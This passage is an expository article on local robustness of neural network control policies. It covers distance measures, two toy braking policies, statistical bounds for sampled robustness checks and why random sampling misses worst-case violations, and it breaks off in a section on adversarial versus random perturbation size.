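# Local robustness of neural network policies: sampled checks and formal verification

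## What local robustness of a policy means

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a policy is a function that takes the state, a description of the current situation, and returns either an action or a probability for each available action. In most recent work, the function is a neural network trained by trial and error. A policy is locally robust at a given state if it returns nearly the same output for every state in a small neighbourhood around it. An engineer can test for this by running the policy on a sample of nearby states and comparing the outputs, or can use formal verification to look for a proof that covers the whole neighbourhood. Either result means little without definitions of "small" and "nearly the same", which researchers define in different ways.

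### States, networks and outputs

A state s is a list of numbers, such as the joint angles of a robot or the pixel values of a game screen. The policy π maps s to an output distribution π(·|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. A deterministic policy, which returns a single action for each state, is a special case.

The network behind π is usually a ReLU network or something close to it. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a ReLU network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every component, except that the last layer has no ReLU. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the network is piecewise linear. It divides the state space into regions, and inside each region its raw output is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

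For a finite list of actions, the network's raw output is one score zₐ per action, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(zₐ) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. With only two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference z between the scores, and softmax reduces to sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, the network typically computes the mean μ(s) of a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix C is the same in every state. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) work with exactly these two classes, softmax policies and Gaussian policies with fixed covariance.

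### Why the input is never exact

The neighbours of s matter because a controller rarely receives s itself. Everett lists sensor noise, imperfect state estimates, unknown initial conditions and deliberate attacks as problems at the input. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is slightly off, a route that would be safe from the reported position can run into a wall when the car starts from its true position.

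In their formal model, which later work has largely adopted, an adversary replaces the true state s with some s′ from an allowed set of neighbouring states. The policy acts on s′, while the environment transitions from s. The adversary can represent worst-case measurement error as well as a deliberate attacker. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) likewise treats the neighbourhood as a description of sensor noise or estimation error.

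### The property

Let B(s, ε) be the perturbation neighbourhood of the reference state s, meaning the set of all states s′ in which no coordinate differs from that of s by more than ε. This is a box with s at its centre. Let D be some measure of the difference between two distributions and δ a threshold. The policy π is locally robust at s if

D(π(·|s), π(·|s′)) ≤ δ for every s′ in B(s, ε).

A state in the box that breaks the inequality is a violation, or counterexample, and a single one makes the property false. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still uses a box of radius ε and the largest difference between output distributions inside it. If a sensor reading lies within ε of the true state, the true state also lies within ε of the reading, because the box is symmetric. A check centred on the reading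 therefore covers the true state.

The inequality compares the policy only with itself, so a policy can be very robust even where π(·|s) is a bad output. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives an example from a grid game in which a taxi collects and delivers passengers. For deterministic policies, it computes the connected region of states around a given state in which the chosen action stays the same. In a state where the taxi stood on the passenger's square, an untrained network drove north into a wall, and its region had 9 states. The fully trained network correctly picked the passenger up, and its region had only 3. A pickup is right in very few situations, so the region should be small. In a state where the taxi only had to drive south, the trained network's region had 125 states and a half-trained network's had 1.

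In one common case, proving robustness also proves safety. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the requirement is that no reading in the box leads to the action "forward". If the policy turns left at the reference state, and turning left is safe, proving that the action never changes within the box also proves that the robot never drives forward from it.

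### Measuring the difference between two distributions

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of actions:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

For a finite list of actions, the total variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all actions a. With two actions, it is the absolute change in the probability of either one. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common.

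Many training methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, KL for short:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over a of P(a) · ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero only when they are equal, has no upper limit, and can change when P and Q are swapped. If a policy brakes with probability 0.731, lowering that probability to 0.631 or raising it to 0.831 gives a total variation distance of 0.1 either way, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.023 for the decrease and 0.031 for the increase.

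The attraction of KL is that it is often easier to compute. For two Gaussians with means μ and μ′ and the same covariance C it has the closed form

KL = ½ (μ − μ′)ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ − μ′),

which is half the squared distance between the means, measured in units of the policy's own spread. Zhang and colleagues go from KL back to total variation through Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(½ · KL(P ‖ Q)).

A KL divergence of at most 2δ² guarantees a total variation distance of at most δ. For δ = 0.1, a KL divergence of at most 0.02 is sufficient. The converse does not hold, since the total variation distance can be below 0.1 even when the KL divergence is above 0.02.

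Suppose that a Gaussian policy sets a torque with standard deviation 0.5, and that a sensor error moves the mean by 0.1. The KL divergence between the original and shifted distributions is 0.02. Pinsker's inequality therefore bounds the total variation distance at 0.1, and the exact value is about 0.08. If the standard deviation is 0.05 instead, the same shift gives a total variation distance of about 0.68, because the two bell curves overlap much less. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, any change in the action makes the distance 1, and Zhang and colleagues call the measure malformed for that case. They add Gaussian noise to the action before comparing, so that keeping the policies close means keeping the distance between the two actions small.

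### Two example policies

A pair of very small policies is enough to show most of what can happen. A vehicle has two actions, "brake" and "continue". Its controller receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each a scaled sensor error between −1 and 1. The reference state is (0, 0), where both sensors are exact, and ε = 1, so the perturbation neighbourhood is the full square of possible errors. The threshold is δ = 0.1 in total variation. Both policies brake with probability sigmoid(z), and they differ in how they compute z:

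- Policy A: z = 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- Policy B: the same z, minus 40 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9)

At the reference state every ReLU term is zero, so z = 1 and both policies brake with probability 0.731. With two actions, a total variation distance of at most 0.1 means a braking probability between 0.631 and 0.831. Inverting the sigmoid shows that z must stay between about 0.537 and 1.593.

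Policy A satisfies the property because its braking probability changes by at most about 0.087 anywhere in the square. Policy B breaks the property, but only near the corner (1, 1), where both sensors err by almost the maximum in the same direction. At the corner itself, it brakes with probability 0.076, so a vehicle that would have braked about three times in four almost always continues. The proofs are in the section on formal verification.

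Policy A satisfies the property at δ = 0.1 with some margin, but somebody who computed only the KL divergence could not certify it. Its largest KL divergence from the reference is about 0.0226, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees the property only up to 0.02.

### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

Much of the older literature on neural networks concerns classifiers, which assign a label to an input. In that work, local robustness means that the label stays the same. The equivalent for a policy is that its most probable action stays the same. For a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, this is equivalent to the definition above. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the total variation distance is then 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so every threshold below 1 gives the same result.

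For a policy that samples its actions, a change in the top action does not imply a large change in the action probabilities, or vice versa. Suppose the probabilities of braking and continuing change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The top action changes, but the total variation distance is only 0.02 and the vehicle behaves almost exactly as before. If the braking probability instead falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the top action is still "brake", but the distance is 0.44 and the vehicle continues 45% of the time instead of 1%. If the top action's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2δ at the reference state, a distance of at most δ cannot change the top action. This gap is 0.462 for policies A and B, so "brake" remains their top action wherever they meet the threshold of 0.1.

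A small violation probability is a weaker property than the robustness defined above, which allows no violations. The violation probability is the chance that a state drawn from a stated distribution over the neighbourhood is a violation, so a bound on it allows violations that are rare under that distribution. *gRoMA* (2023) contrasts yes-or-no definitions of robustness with a score of this type, the probability that a small input change moves a network's confidence in a label by less than δ. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), which studies agents built from language models, makes the same distinction between uniform and probabilistic robustness. It prefers the probabilistic kind because the uniform kind can be too restrictive in practice, but it measures the agent's total reward rather than its output distribution. Both policies in the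 running example are continuous functions of their inputs, so any violation comes with a small patch of violations around it. Policy B's violation probability under uniform sampling is therefore above zero, by an amount that depends on the size of the patch.

Robustness at all states is a much stronger property than local robustness, which, as *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) points out, covers only one neighbourhood at a time. A policy can be locally robust at (0, 0) and erratic everywhere else. Global robustness has to be defined carefully, because a classifier with more than one label must change its answer somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) handles this by adding an output that means "cannot certify", which has to separate the regions of different labels. For policies with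 graded outputs, it is easier to require that any two states within ε of each other get distributions within δ of each other. A policy that meets this requirement can still change its output completely from one part of the state space to another, as long as it does so gradually.

Global robustness is harder to prove than local robustness. *Reluplex* (2017), an early solver for ReLU networks, had to encode two copies of the network to compare two free inputs, which doubled the number of ReLUs. It also could not limit its search to a small region. It proved global robustness only for small networks.

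Training methods tend to use an intermediate criterion. Pedley and colleagues, for instance, take the largest total variation distance in the box around each state and average it over the states that the policy visits. A low average indicates that the policy is robust overall, but it does not guarantee robustness at any particular state.

### The robustness radius

One can also look for the largest ε at which a policy is robust, rather than fixing ε in advance. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) defines the robustness radius of a deterministic policy π at a state s as the largest ε such that π(s′) = π(s) for every s′ in B(s, ε). (The paper notes that "robustness" has a different meaning in control theory.) For a decision-tree policy that played the video game Pong, the paper reports radii from 0.5 to 2.8 at five random states. Because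 the radius varied this widely for one policy, one shouldn't read much into its value at any one state.

For a stochastic policy, the radius is defined only relative to a threshold δ. It is the largest ε for which every state in B(s, ε) has an output distribution within δ of the reference, so it never shrinks as δ grows. At δ = 0.1, policy B has a radius of about 0.962 at (0, 0). If the same network always took its more probable action, its radius in Bastani and colleagues' sense would be about 0.969, because the braking probability has to fall a little further before "continue" becomes more likely than "brake". Policy A has no violation in the square, so its radius is at least 1.

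The radius is also the distance to the nearest violation, so the same quantity appears under other names. Everett calls the corresponding problem the minimal adversarial example problem, and Elashkin and Grumberg look for minimal counterfactuals, the closest states in which the action differs. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) applies the same reversal to the probabilities in a model of the sensors. Its radius is how far those probabilities can drift before the policy's expected reward falls by more than a set amount.

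### Choosing ε and δ

Ideally ε matches the sensor's error. If a rangefinder is accurate to within 10 centimetres, the box should extend 10 centimetres along that coordinate. A larger box is not always a better test, because it may include states that call for a different action, as in the taxi's pickup. No single ε therefore suits every state. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues similarly that, for classifiers, an input deep inside the region of one label should have a large radius, while even a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input close to a boundary.

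Researchers mostly choose the perturbation size by convention. Zhang and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 1.5 on simulated robots, depending on the robot. On video games with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, they used 1/255, which is one step of an ordinary 8-bit pixel. Six years later, Andam and colleagues used 0.05 for a simulated walker, 0.075 for a hopper and 0.15 for a running robot. They say they chose these values to allow comparison with earlier evaluations. That is a fair reason for a benchmark, but it doesn't establish whether any of these numbers resembles the error of a real sensor.

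The numbers also depend on units. Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised states, after a preprocessing step has put the coordinates on comparable scales. If that step divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, ε = 0.05 means a twentieth of a standard deviation, which could be a millimetre for one coordinate and a metre per second for another. In the running example, suppose an input of 1 stands for an error of 10 centimetres. An engineer could rescale both inputs so that 1 stands for 9 centimetres and adjust the weights to match, without changing the vehicle's behaviour. But if ε stays at 1, policy B now passes, because the new box ends at 0.9 on the old scale and the policy's violations start only beyond 0.962. Elashkin and Grumberg face a discrete version of this problem, because the user chooses which variables describe a state, and that choice affects which states are next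 to each other.

For δ there is less convention to lean on. Zhang and colleagues and Andam and colleagues train policies to keep the difference between distributions small, which does not require anyone to say how small is small enough. A pass-or-fail check does require it. One way to think about the number is that a total variation distance of δ allows two random draws, one from each distribution, to be paired up so that they disagree with probability δ and no more. At δ = 0.1, then, a sensor error may change at most one braking decision in ten. Whether that is tolerable depends on the vehicle, and the verdict on both example policies can turn on it:

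| ε | δ (total variation) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | robust | not robust |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | robust | robust |
| 1 | 0.08 | not robust | not robust |
| 1 | 0.7 | robust | robust |

A policy can pass a loose threshold even when its behavior changes a lot. In the last row, Policy B passes at δ = 0.7 although its braking probability drops by about 0.655 at the corner, from 0.731 to 0.076.

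## Testing by sampling: the procedure and what a pass proves

A sampled check tests local robustness by running the policy on states drawn at random from the perturbation neighbourhood. It has five steps:

1. Fix the reference state s, the radius ε, the threshold δ, the number of draws n, a decision rule, and a sampling distribution over B(s, ε), such as the uniform one.
2. Run the policy on s and keep the output distribution π(·|s).
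3. Draw n states independently from the sampling distribution.
4. Run the policy on each drawn state s′ and compute the distance D(π(·|s), π(·|s′)).
5. Apply the decision rule to the n distances.

The check takes n + 1 forward passes (single evaluations of the network) and needs no access to weights or gradients. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, set up the problem in this general form. Their method takes a network, a sampling distribution and a function of the input that is at least zero wherever the property fails. For local robustness, that function is the distance minus δ. The check works with any architecture, and its running time grows only in proportion to that of a forward pass, which can be tiny. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent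 Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated a small policy on a million random inputs in about 0.02 seconds. An exact method took almost four minutes on the same task.

### Three decision rules

Under the strictest rule, the policy fails if any sampled distance exceeds δ. Such a failure is conclusive because anyone can rerun the policy on the same state and reproduce the violation, while a pass is only statistical evidence of robustness.

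A second option is to accept the policy if the fraction of samples that violate the property is below some limit, such as 1%. This rule tests the violation probability instead of local robustness. Mangal, Nori and Orso defend this kind of property in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, arguing that a network that misbehaves only on very unlikely inputs may reasonably count as robust.

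An engineer could also average the distances and compare the mean with δ. Policy B passes this test easily. It differs from policy A only where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.9, a corner that fills 0.125% of the square. Even if every state in that corner had the worst distance of 0.655, the corner would add less than 0.001 to the mean. Everywhere else the distance from the reference output is at most 0.087, so the mean is also at most about 0.087. Under uniform sampling it is about 0.034, because the distance is zero on half of the square.

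More samples don't help, since the mean really is below 0.1. A mean of 0.034 implies only that at most 34% of the states can have a distance above 0.1, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 0.034. The mean rule is close to useless as a test of local robustness, though the mean is a fair summary of typical behaviour.

### What a clean run proves

Let p be the violation probability under the chosen sampling distribution. The chance that n independent draws all miss the violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), this chance is below 5%. After a clean run, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that

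p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. A clean run of 1,000 draws gives a bound of 0.003. Solving for n gives the number of clean draws needed for a chosen bound:

| Upper bound on p | Clean draws needed, 95% confidence | Clean draws needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
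| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, which is the main attraction of sampling for large policies. Raising the confidence takes few extra draws, but a bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

The bound of 0.003 limits how often a random state in the neighbourhood is a violation. The 95% confidence level means that a policy whose violation probability is above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that such results are a probability of a probability, with two parameters that somebody has to justify. This is awkward, but a finite sample can't prove that p is below 0.003.

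The bound stays above zero for every n, so a clean run never proves local robustness. A clean run also doesn't limit the size of a violation. Policy B can easily produce a clean run of 1,000 draws, as the next section explains, but its worst state nearly reverses the decision to brake. Whether a violation probability of 0.003 is small depends on how often the policy acts. If a controller near this state decides ten times a second, with a fresh sensor error each time, that probability means about one violation every half minute.

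### When the sample contains violations

A sample with violations disproves local robustness, but it still holds information about p. Suppose k of the n draws are violations. The Clopper–Pearson interval consists of the values of p that remain compatible with k. For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper end is the p at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower end is the p at which k or more would. Software computes both from the beta distribution:

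- lower end: the 0.025 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0
- upper end: the 0.975 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), or 1 if k = n

With 2 violations in 1,000 draws, the interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.0072. An engineer who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which gives 0.0063. When there are no violations (k = 0), this upper limit reduces to the formula for a clean run.

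*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval instead of the textbook normal approximation, which is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1 and gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. The paper also calculates how many trials it takes to show, at 90% confidence, that a failure probability is at most 0.05: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten, and 2,275 with a hundred. The number of trials needed rises steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

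The violating-fraction rule should therefore compare the upper confidence limit, not the raw fraction, with the permitted rate. One policy that GS and colleagues tested, a simulated car controller, failed in 4.60% of 10,000 trials, below the permitted 5%. They rejected it because the upper confidence limit was 5.10%.

### The largest sampled distance

The largest distance in the sample, M, can underestimate the largest distance in the neighbourhood but never overestimate it. *VESPA*, a 2026 paper on verifying policies, relies on this fact when it measures how much its computed boxes overshoot the exact range of values. It approximates the exact range by dense sampling, which can only underestimate the range, so the measured overshoot is at least as large as the real one.

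M bounds a quantile of the distances. If a random state's distance exceeds q with probability p, all n draws fall at or below q with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 draws and p = 0.003, that probability is below 5%, so M is at least q in more than 95% of runs. M is therefore a 95% upper confidence bound on the 99.7% quantile, but the distances for the remaining 0.3% of states can be larger by any amount. For example, when a run on policy B misses the violating corner, M is 0.087 while the true maximum is 0.655.

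To bound the maximum itself, one needs to know how fast the output can change between sampled states. Forward passes alone don't supply that.

### Sampled checks in recent work

The closest match to the procedure above is *gRoMA*, from image classification, which estimates a robustness score by sampling around each image and averages the results over 100 images per category. Its 2023 experiments used ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.07 and gave average scores between 99.52% and 99.91%. The underlying local method fits a normal distribution to the network's confidence scores to estimate small probabilities from few samples. These estimates can be wrong when the data are not normally distributed. For example, a normal curve with the same mean and spread as policy A's distances would put about 4% of them above 0.1, when none are. The tool runs a goodness-of-fit test first, and policy A's distances would fail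 such a test because half of them are exactly zero. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) applies statistical estimation of local robustness to language models while they are in use.

In recent work on control policies, researchers have mostly counted bad outcomes instead of measuring distances between output distributions. GS and colleagues consider a buyer who accesses a policy as a remote service and can only send states and receive actions. They ran 10,000 independent episodes for each combination of policy and noise setting and counted an episode as a failure if the policy missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget. A policy passed if the upper limit on its failure probability, at 90% confidence, was at most 0.05. Without added noise, only two of the twelve policies passed.

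Marzari and Marchesini checked single decisions. Their policies were recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, and they asked how often a memory state that could really arise would lead to an undesired action, such as driving into an obstacle. They sized their samples with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2η²)

draws to estimate a probability to within η with confidence 1 − α. On their smallest navigation task, about 127,000 usable samples put the violation rate at 1.42%, with an error of at most 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. The exact rate was 1.44%.

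Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for showing that violations are rare. Estimating p to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million draws, while 2,995 draws with no violations are enough to bound p at 0.001. However, the inequality works for any probability, and also for averages of quantities between 0 and 1. For 1,000 sampled distances, its one-sided form puts the true mean at most 0.039 above the sample mean, at 95% confidence. Policy B would typically pass the mean rule even with 0.039 added to its sample mean.

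### How the guarantee is lost

All these formulas assume that the tester fixed the plan before drawing the sample. If a policy's true violation probability is 0.003, just above the bound for 1,000 clean draws, each run of 1,000 draws has about a 5% chance of coming out clean. An engineer who blames each failed run on a glitch and starts again is more likely than not to get a clean run within 14 attempts.

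Checking the results as they come in causes a similar problem. GS and colleagues suggest sampling adaptively, with more episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Rejecting a policy early can't cause a false acceptance, but accepting one early can. Suppose an evaluator uses the group's sample-size calculation as a stopping rule, accepting after 45 episodes with no failures, otherwise after 77 with at most one, after 105 with at most two, or after 132 with at most three. A policy that fails 5% of the time has at most a 10% chance of passing any one of these tests, but about a 20% chance of passing at least one. The simplest remedies are to fix n in advance or to divide the permitted error among the planned checks.

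Testing many states raises the same problem. If an engineer bounds the violation probability at 100 reference states, each with 95% confidence, up to five of the bounds will be wrong on average. For all 100 to hold together with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction gives each state an error allowance of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A bound of 0.001 then takes 7,598 clean draws per state instead of 2,995. GS and colleagues applied this correction across the nine combinations of noise levels in each family of tests. The correction requires few extra draws for the protection it gives, because the number required per state grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

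*gRoMA* avoids the correction by averaging over states, but the average doesn't show whether the policy is robust around each one. A policy can have an excellent average and still violate the threshold almost everywhere around one of the states.

If an engineer waits until after seeing the distances to choose δ, and sets it equal to M, the largest sampled distance, the 0.003 bound still holds for that δ, by the quantile argument above. But every policy would pass this test. Policy B would pass at δ = 0.65 as readily as at 0.1, and the threshold would no longer represent what the vehicle can tolerate.

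Shrinking ε until a fresh sample contains no failures combines this fault with multiple testing, since each radius tried is another chance of a false pass. Even a correct result at the smaller radius, such as policy B's at ε = 0.95, may no longer cover the sensor's error.

There are principled ways to vary the neighbourhood. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) fixes a loss of return in advance and derives the perturbation set from it, so the permitted error can differ from state to state and from input to input. A fragile policy presumably gets a smaller set, so the informative result is the size of the set rather than a pass on it.

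### The sampling distribution

A violation probability is defined only for a given distribution of sensor errors. Changing the distribution can change the probability even when the policy and the neighbourhood stay the same. Under independent uniform errors, policy B's violation probability is about 0.07%. If both sensors share a cause of error, such as temperature, and always err by the same amount, it rises to about 1.9%. If the two errors are independent and each follows a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, cut off at the edge of the square, it falls below one in a million.

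Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, accept using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, and think the result is still useful. It may be useful for comparing two policies, but the example shows that it gives little information about the rate of violations in service.

Experiments on trained policies show large effects too. In a simulated navigation task, GS and colleagues found that one policy failed in 47.9% of episodes under Gaussian noise and 32.2% under uniform noise of the same nominal intensity. They also found that a different policy on that task failed in 25.2% of episodes under uniform sensor noise at level 0.05, but in only 2.9% under an adversarial perturbation at level 0.06. A larger, worst-case perturbation should do at least as much harm as a random one, so either the two scales differ or the attack was weak.

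Marzari and Marchesini give the clearest example of sampling from the wrong distribution. When they sampled memory states uniformly, they estimated a violation rate of 23.87% on their smallest task, although the exact rate was 1.44%, because most of those states could never arise in operation. They used a million samples, which made the estimate precise but did not remove the bias. Here the error overstated the violation rate, but in other cases it could understate it.

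Sensor errors can also persist over time. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for robustness experiments, offers Gaussian and uniform noise drawn afresh at each step, an offset drawn once and held for the whole episode, and an adversarial search within a box. A check with independent draws best matches the noise that is redrawn at each step. With a held offset, a vehicle that draws a bad offset has the same error at every decision.

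The violation probability doesn't matter against a deliberate attacker, who will look for a violation and use it. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes using verification to assess robustness to attacks and testing to assess robustness to random corruption. Random corruption comes in many kinds, though, and *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that robustness to one tested change doesn't ensure robustness to another, even when both affect the same component. It recommends that every robustness claim name the changes tested.

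### When only the chosen actions are visible

So far each forward pass has returned the whole output distribution, but a remote service may return only an action sampled from it. This makes no difference if the policy is deterministic. If it is stochastic, a single "brake" is almost no evidence of whether the braking probability is 0.73 or 0.63, so the tester has to query each state many times. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) makes the related point about attacks that one sampled action doesn't capture the vulnerability of the whole distribution.

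Drawing one action at each of many states estimates only the average braking probability over the neighbourhood, so opposite changes cancel. A policy that brakes much more often in half of the states and much less often in the other half would look unchanged.

With two actions, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of draws per state. To estimate one braking probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 draws. With K actions, the total variation distance involves every set of actions, and applying the inequality to all of them gives

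m ≥ (K · ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / (2η²)

draws to bring the estimated distribution within a total variation distance η of the true one. For 18 actions, η = 0.01 and α = 0.05, that is about 77,000 draws at a single state.

Too few draws make a stable policy look unstable. Suppose the true braking probability is 0.731 at both the reference state and a neighbour, and a tester draws 100 actions at each. The two frequencies will differ by about 0.05 on average, and by more than 0.1 roughly one time in ten. Because a single violation fails the policy, even a constant policy would almost certainly fail a check of 1,000 states.

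The comparison with δ therefore needs a margin. If the estimates at s and s′ are each within η of the truth, the estimated distance can be off by up to 2η. So s′ is not a violation if the estimated distance is at most δ − 2η, and it is a violation if the estimated distance is above δ + 2η. In between, the tester must draw more actions or leave the state undecided. If the tester compares the estimate directly with δ, a pass shows only that the true distance is at most δ + 2η.

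Policy A needs many draws because its largest distance, 0.0865, is only 0.0135 below the threshold. The true distance plus 2η of estimation error has to stay below δ − 2η, so η can be at most about 0.0034. For a check of 1,000 states in which all the estimates hold together with 95% confidence, this takes roughly 470,000 draws per state, or 470 million in total. If the action probabilities are visible, the same check takes 1,001 forward passes. The calculation is conservative, and a design that stops early at states clearly within the threshold would need fewer draws, provided that the error allowance covers the repeated looks at the data. Even so, a buyer who can get the vendor to return action probabilities should do so.

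Counting fails when actions are continuous. Two samples of real-valued torques will almost never share a value, so the total variation distance between the samples is 1 even where the policy hasn't changed. The tester has to assume something about the shape of the distribution. If the policy is Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 0.5, about 9,600 draws at a state are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and the tester can compute the distance between two such distributions from their means. If the policy isn't Gaussian, the computed distance may be wrong no matter how many actions the tester draws.

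## Why sampled checks miss violations

After a clean run, it is tempting to conclude that the policy is robust at the state the engineer tested. Written out, the reasoning has two premises:

1. None of the n sampled states was a violation.
2. If the neighbourhood contained a violation, n random draws would almost certainly have hit one.

If sampling would very probably find any violation in the neighbourhood, then a check that found none would mean the neighbourhood very probably contains none. This condition does not hold in general, because the chance of sampling a violation depends on how much of the neighbourhood the violations fill, and a single violating state is enough to make the property false.

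A weaker version of premise 2 is true. If violations filled more than about 3/n of the neighbourhood, the n draws would probably have hit one. To conclude that the policy is robust, the engineer also has to know that any violations would fill at least that much of the neighbourhood, and the sample provides no evidence for this.

### Policy B under uniform sampling

Policy B breaks the threshold when z falls below 0.537, which happens when x₁ + x₂ exceeds about 1.9241. The violations therefore form a right triangle in the corner of the square, with two sides of length 0.0759. The triangle has an area of 0.0759²/2 ≈ 0.0029 and the square has an area of 4, so the violation probability is about 0.00072.

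A run of 1,000 uniform draws finds no violation with probability (1 − 0.00072)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 49%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the engineer needs 4,157 draws. If a run of 1,000 finds none, the resulting upper bound of 0.003 on the violating fraction is correct, since the true fraction is about a quarter of that, but policy B still isn't robust.

A clean run is also weak evidence of robustness. Suppose an engineer knows that a controller is either policy A or policy B and thinks the two equally likely. Policy A always produces a clean run and policy B does so 49% of the time, so after a clean run there is still a 33% chance that the controller is policy B. Better analysis of the same outputs would not help much, because the two policies give identical outputs wherever x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.9, and in 29% of runs all 1,000 draws land there.

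Testing the four corners of the square would expose policy B's violations. This takes little computation when there are few inputs, but it works here only because the violations are in a corner. A ReLU network can have violations anywhere in the box, and a box with 30 inputs has over a billion corners.

A limit on how fast the output can change would help more. Policy B's braking probability changes by at most 10 per unit of x₁ + x₂, because z has a slope of at most 40 and the sigmoid a slope of at most 1/4. A state with policy B's largest distance, 0.655, must therefore lie in a patch of violations that fills at least 0.019% of the square. Given that limit, about 15,500 draws without a violation would rule out one as bad as policy B's with 95% confidence. Milder violations could fill a smaller patch and still be missed.

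### The effect of more inputs

Policy B extends easily to d inputs. Let S be their sum, and let

z = 1 + ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 0.5) − 40 · ReLU(S − (d − 0.1)).

With d = 2 this is policy B. For any d, the worst corner lowers the braking probability by the same 0.655, and the violations are the states where S exceeds d − 0.0759. That corner region has volume 0.0759ᵈ/d!, and the whole box has volume 2ᵈ, so the violations fill a share of

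0.0759ᵈ / (d! · 2ᵈ).

| Inputs d | Share of the box | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,157 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 |
| 5 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 4.6 billion |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ | about 1.8 × 10²¹ |

At the speed that Marzari and Marchesini reached, a million states in 0.02 seconds, the last row would take about 1.1 million years.

The policies above misbehave only when every sensor errs by almost the maximum, but sampling can also miss violations in much less extreme policies. Suppose z changes in proportion to S, and violations begin as soon as S exceeds d/2, half its maximum. An adversary can then cause a violation by pushing each input slightly more than halfway to its limit. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so S stays close to zero, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the share of violating states is at most exp(−d/8). A simulated humanoid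 robot in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues has a state of 376 numbers. For a policy of this form with 376 inputs, the share would be below 4 × 10⁻²¹.

### How much smaller a worst-case perturbation can be

The same cancellation occurs in trained networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to change a label is larger than the smallest label-changing perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the result in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the input. For an image network that takes photographs of ordinary size, √d is about 400, so random noise has to be roughly 400 times as large as the smallest label-changing perturbation before the label changes.

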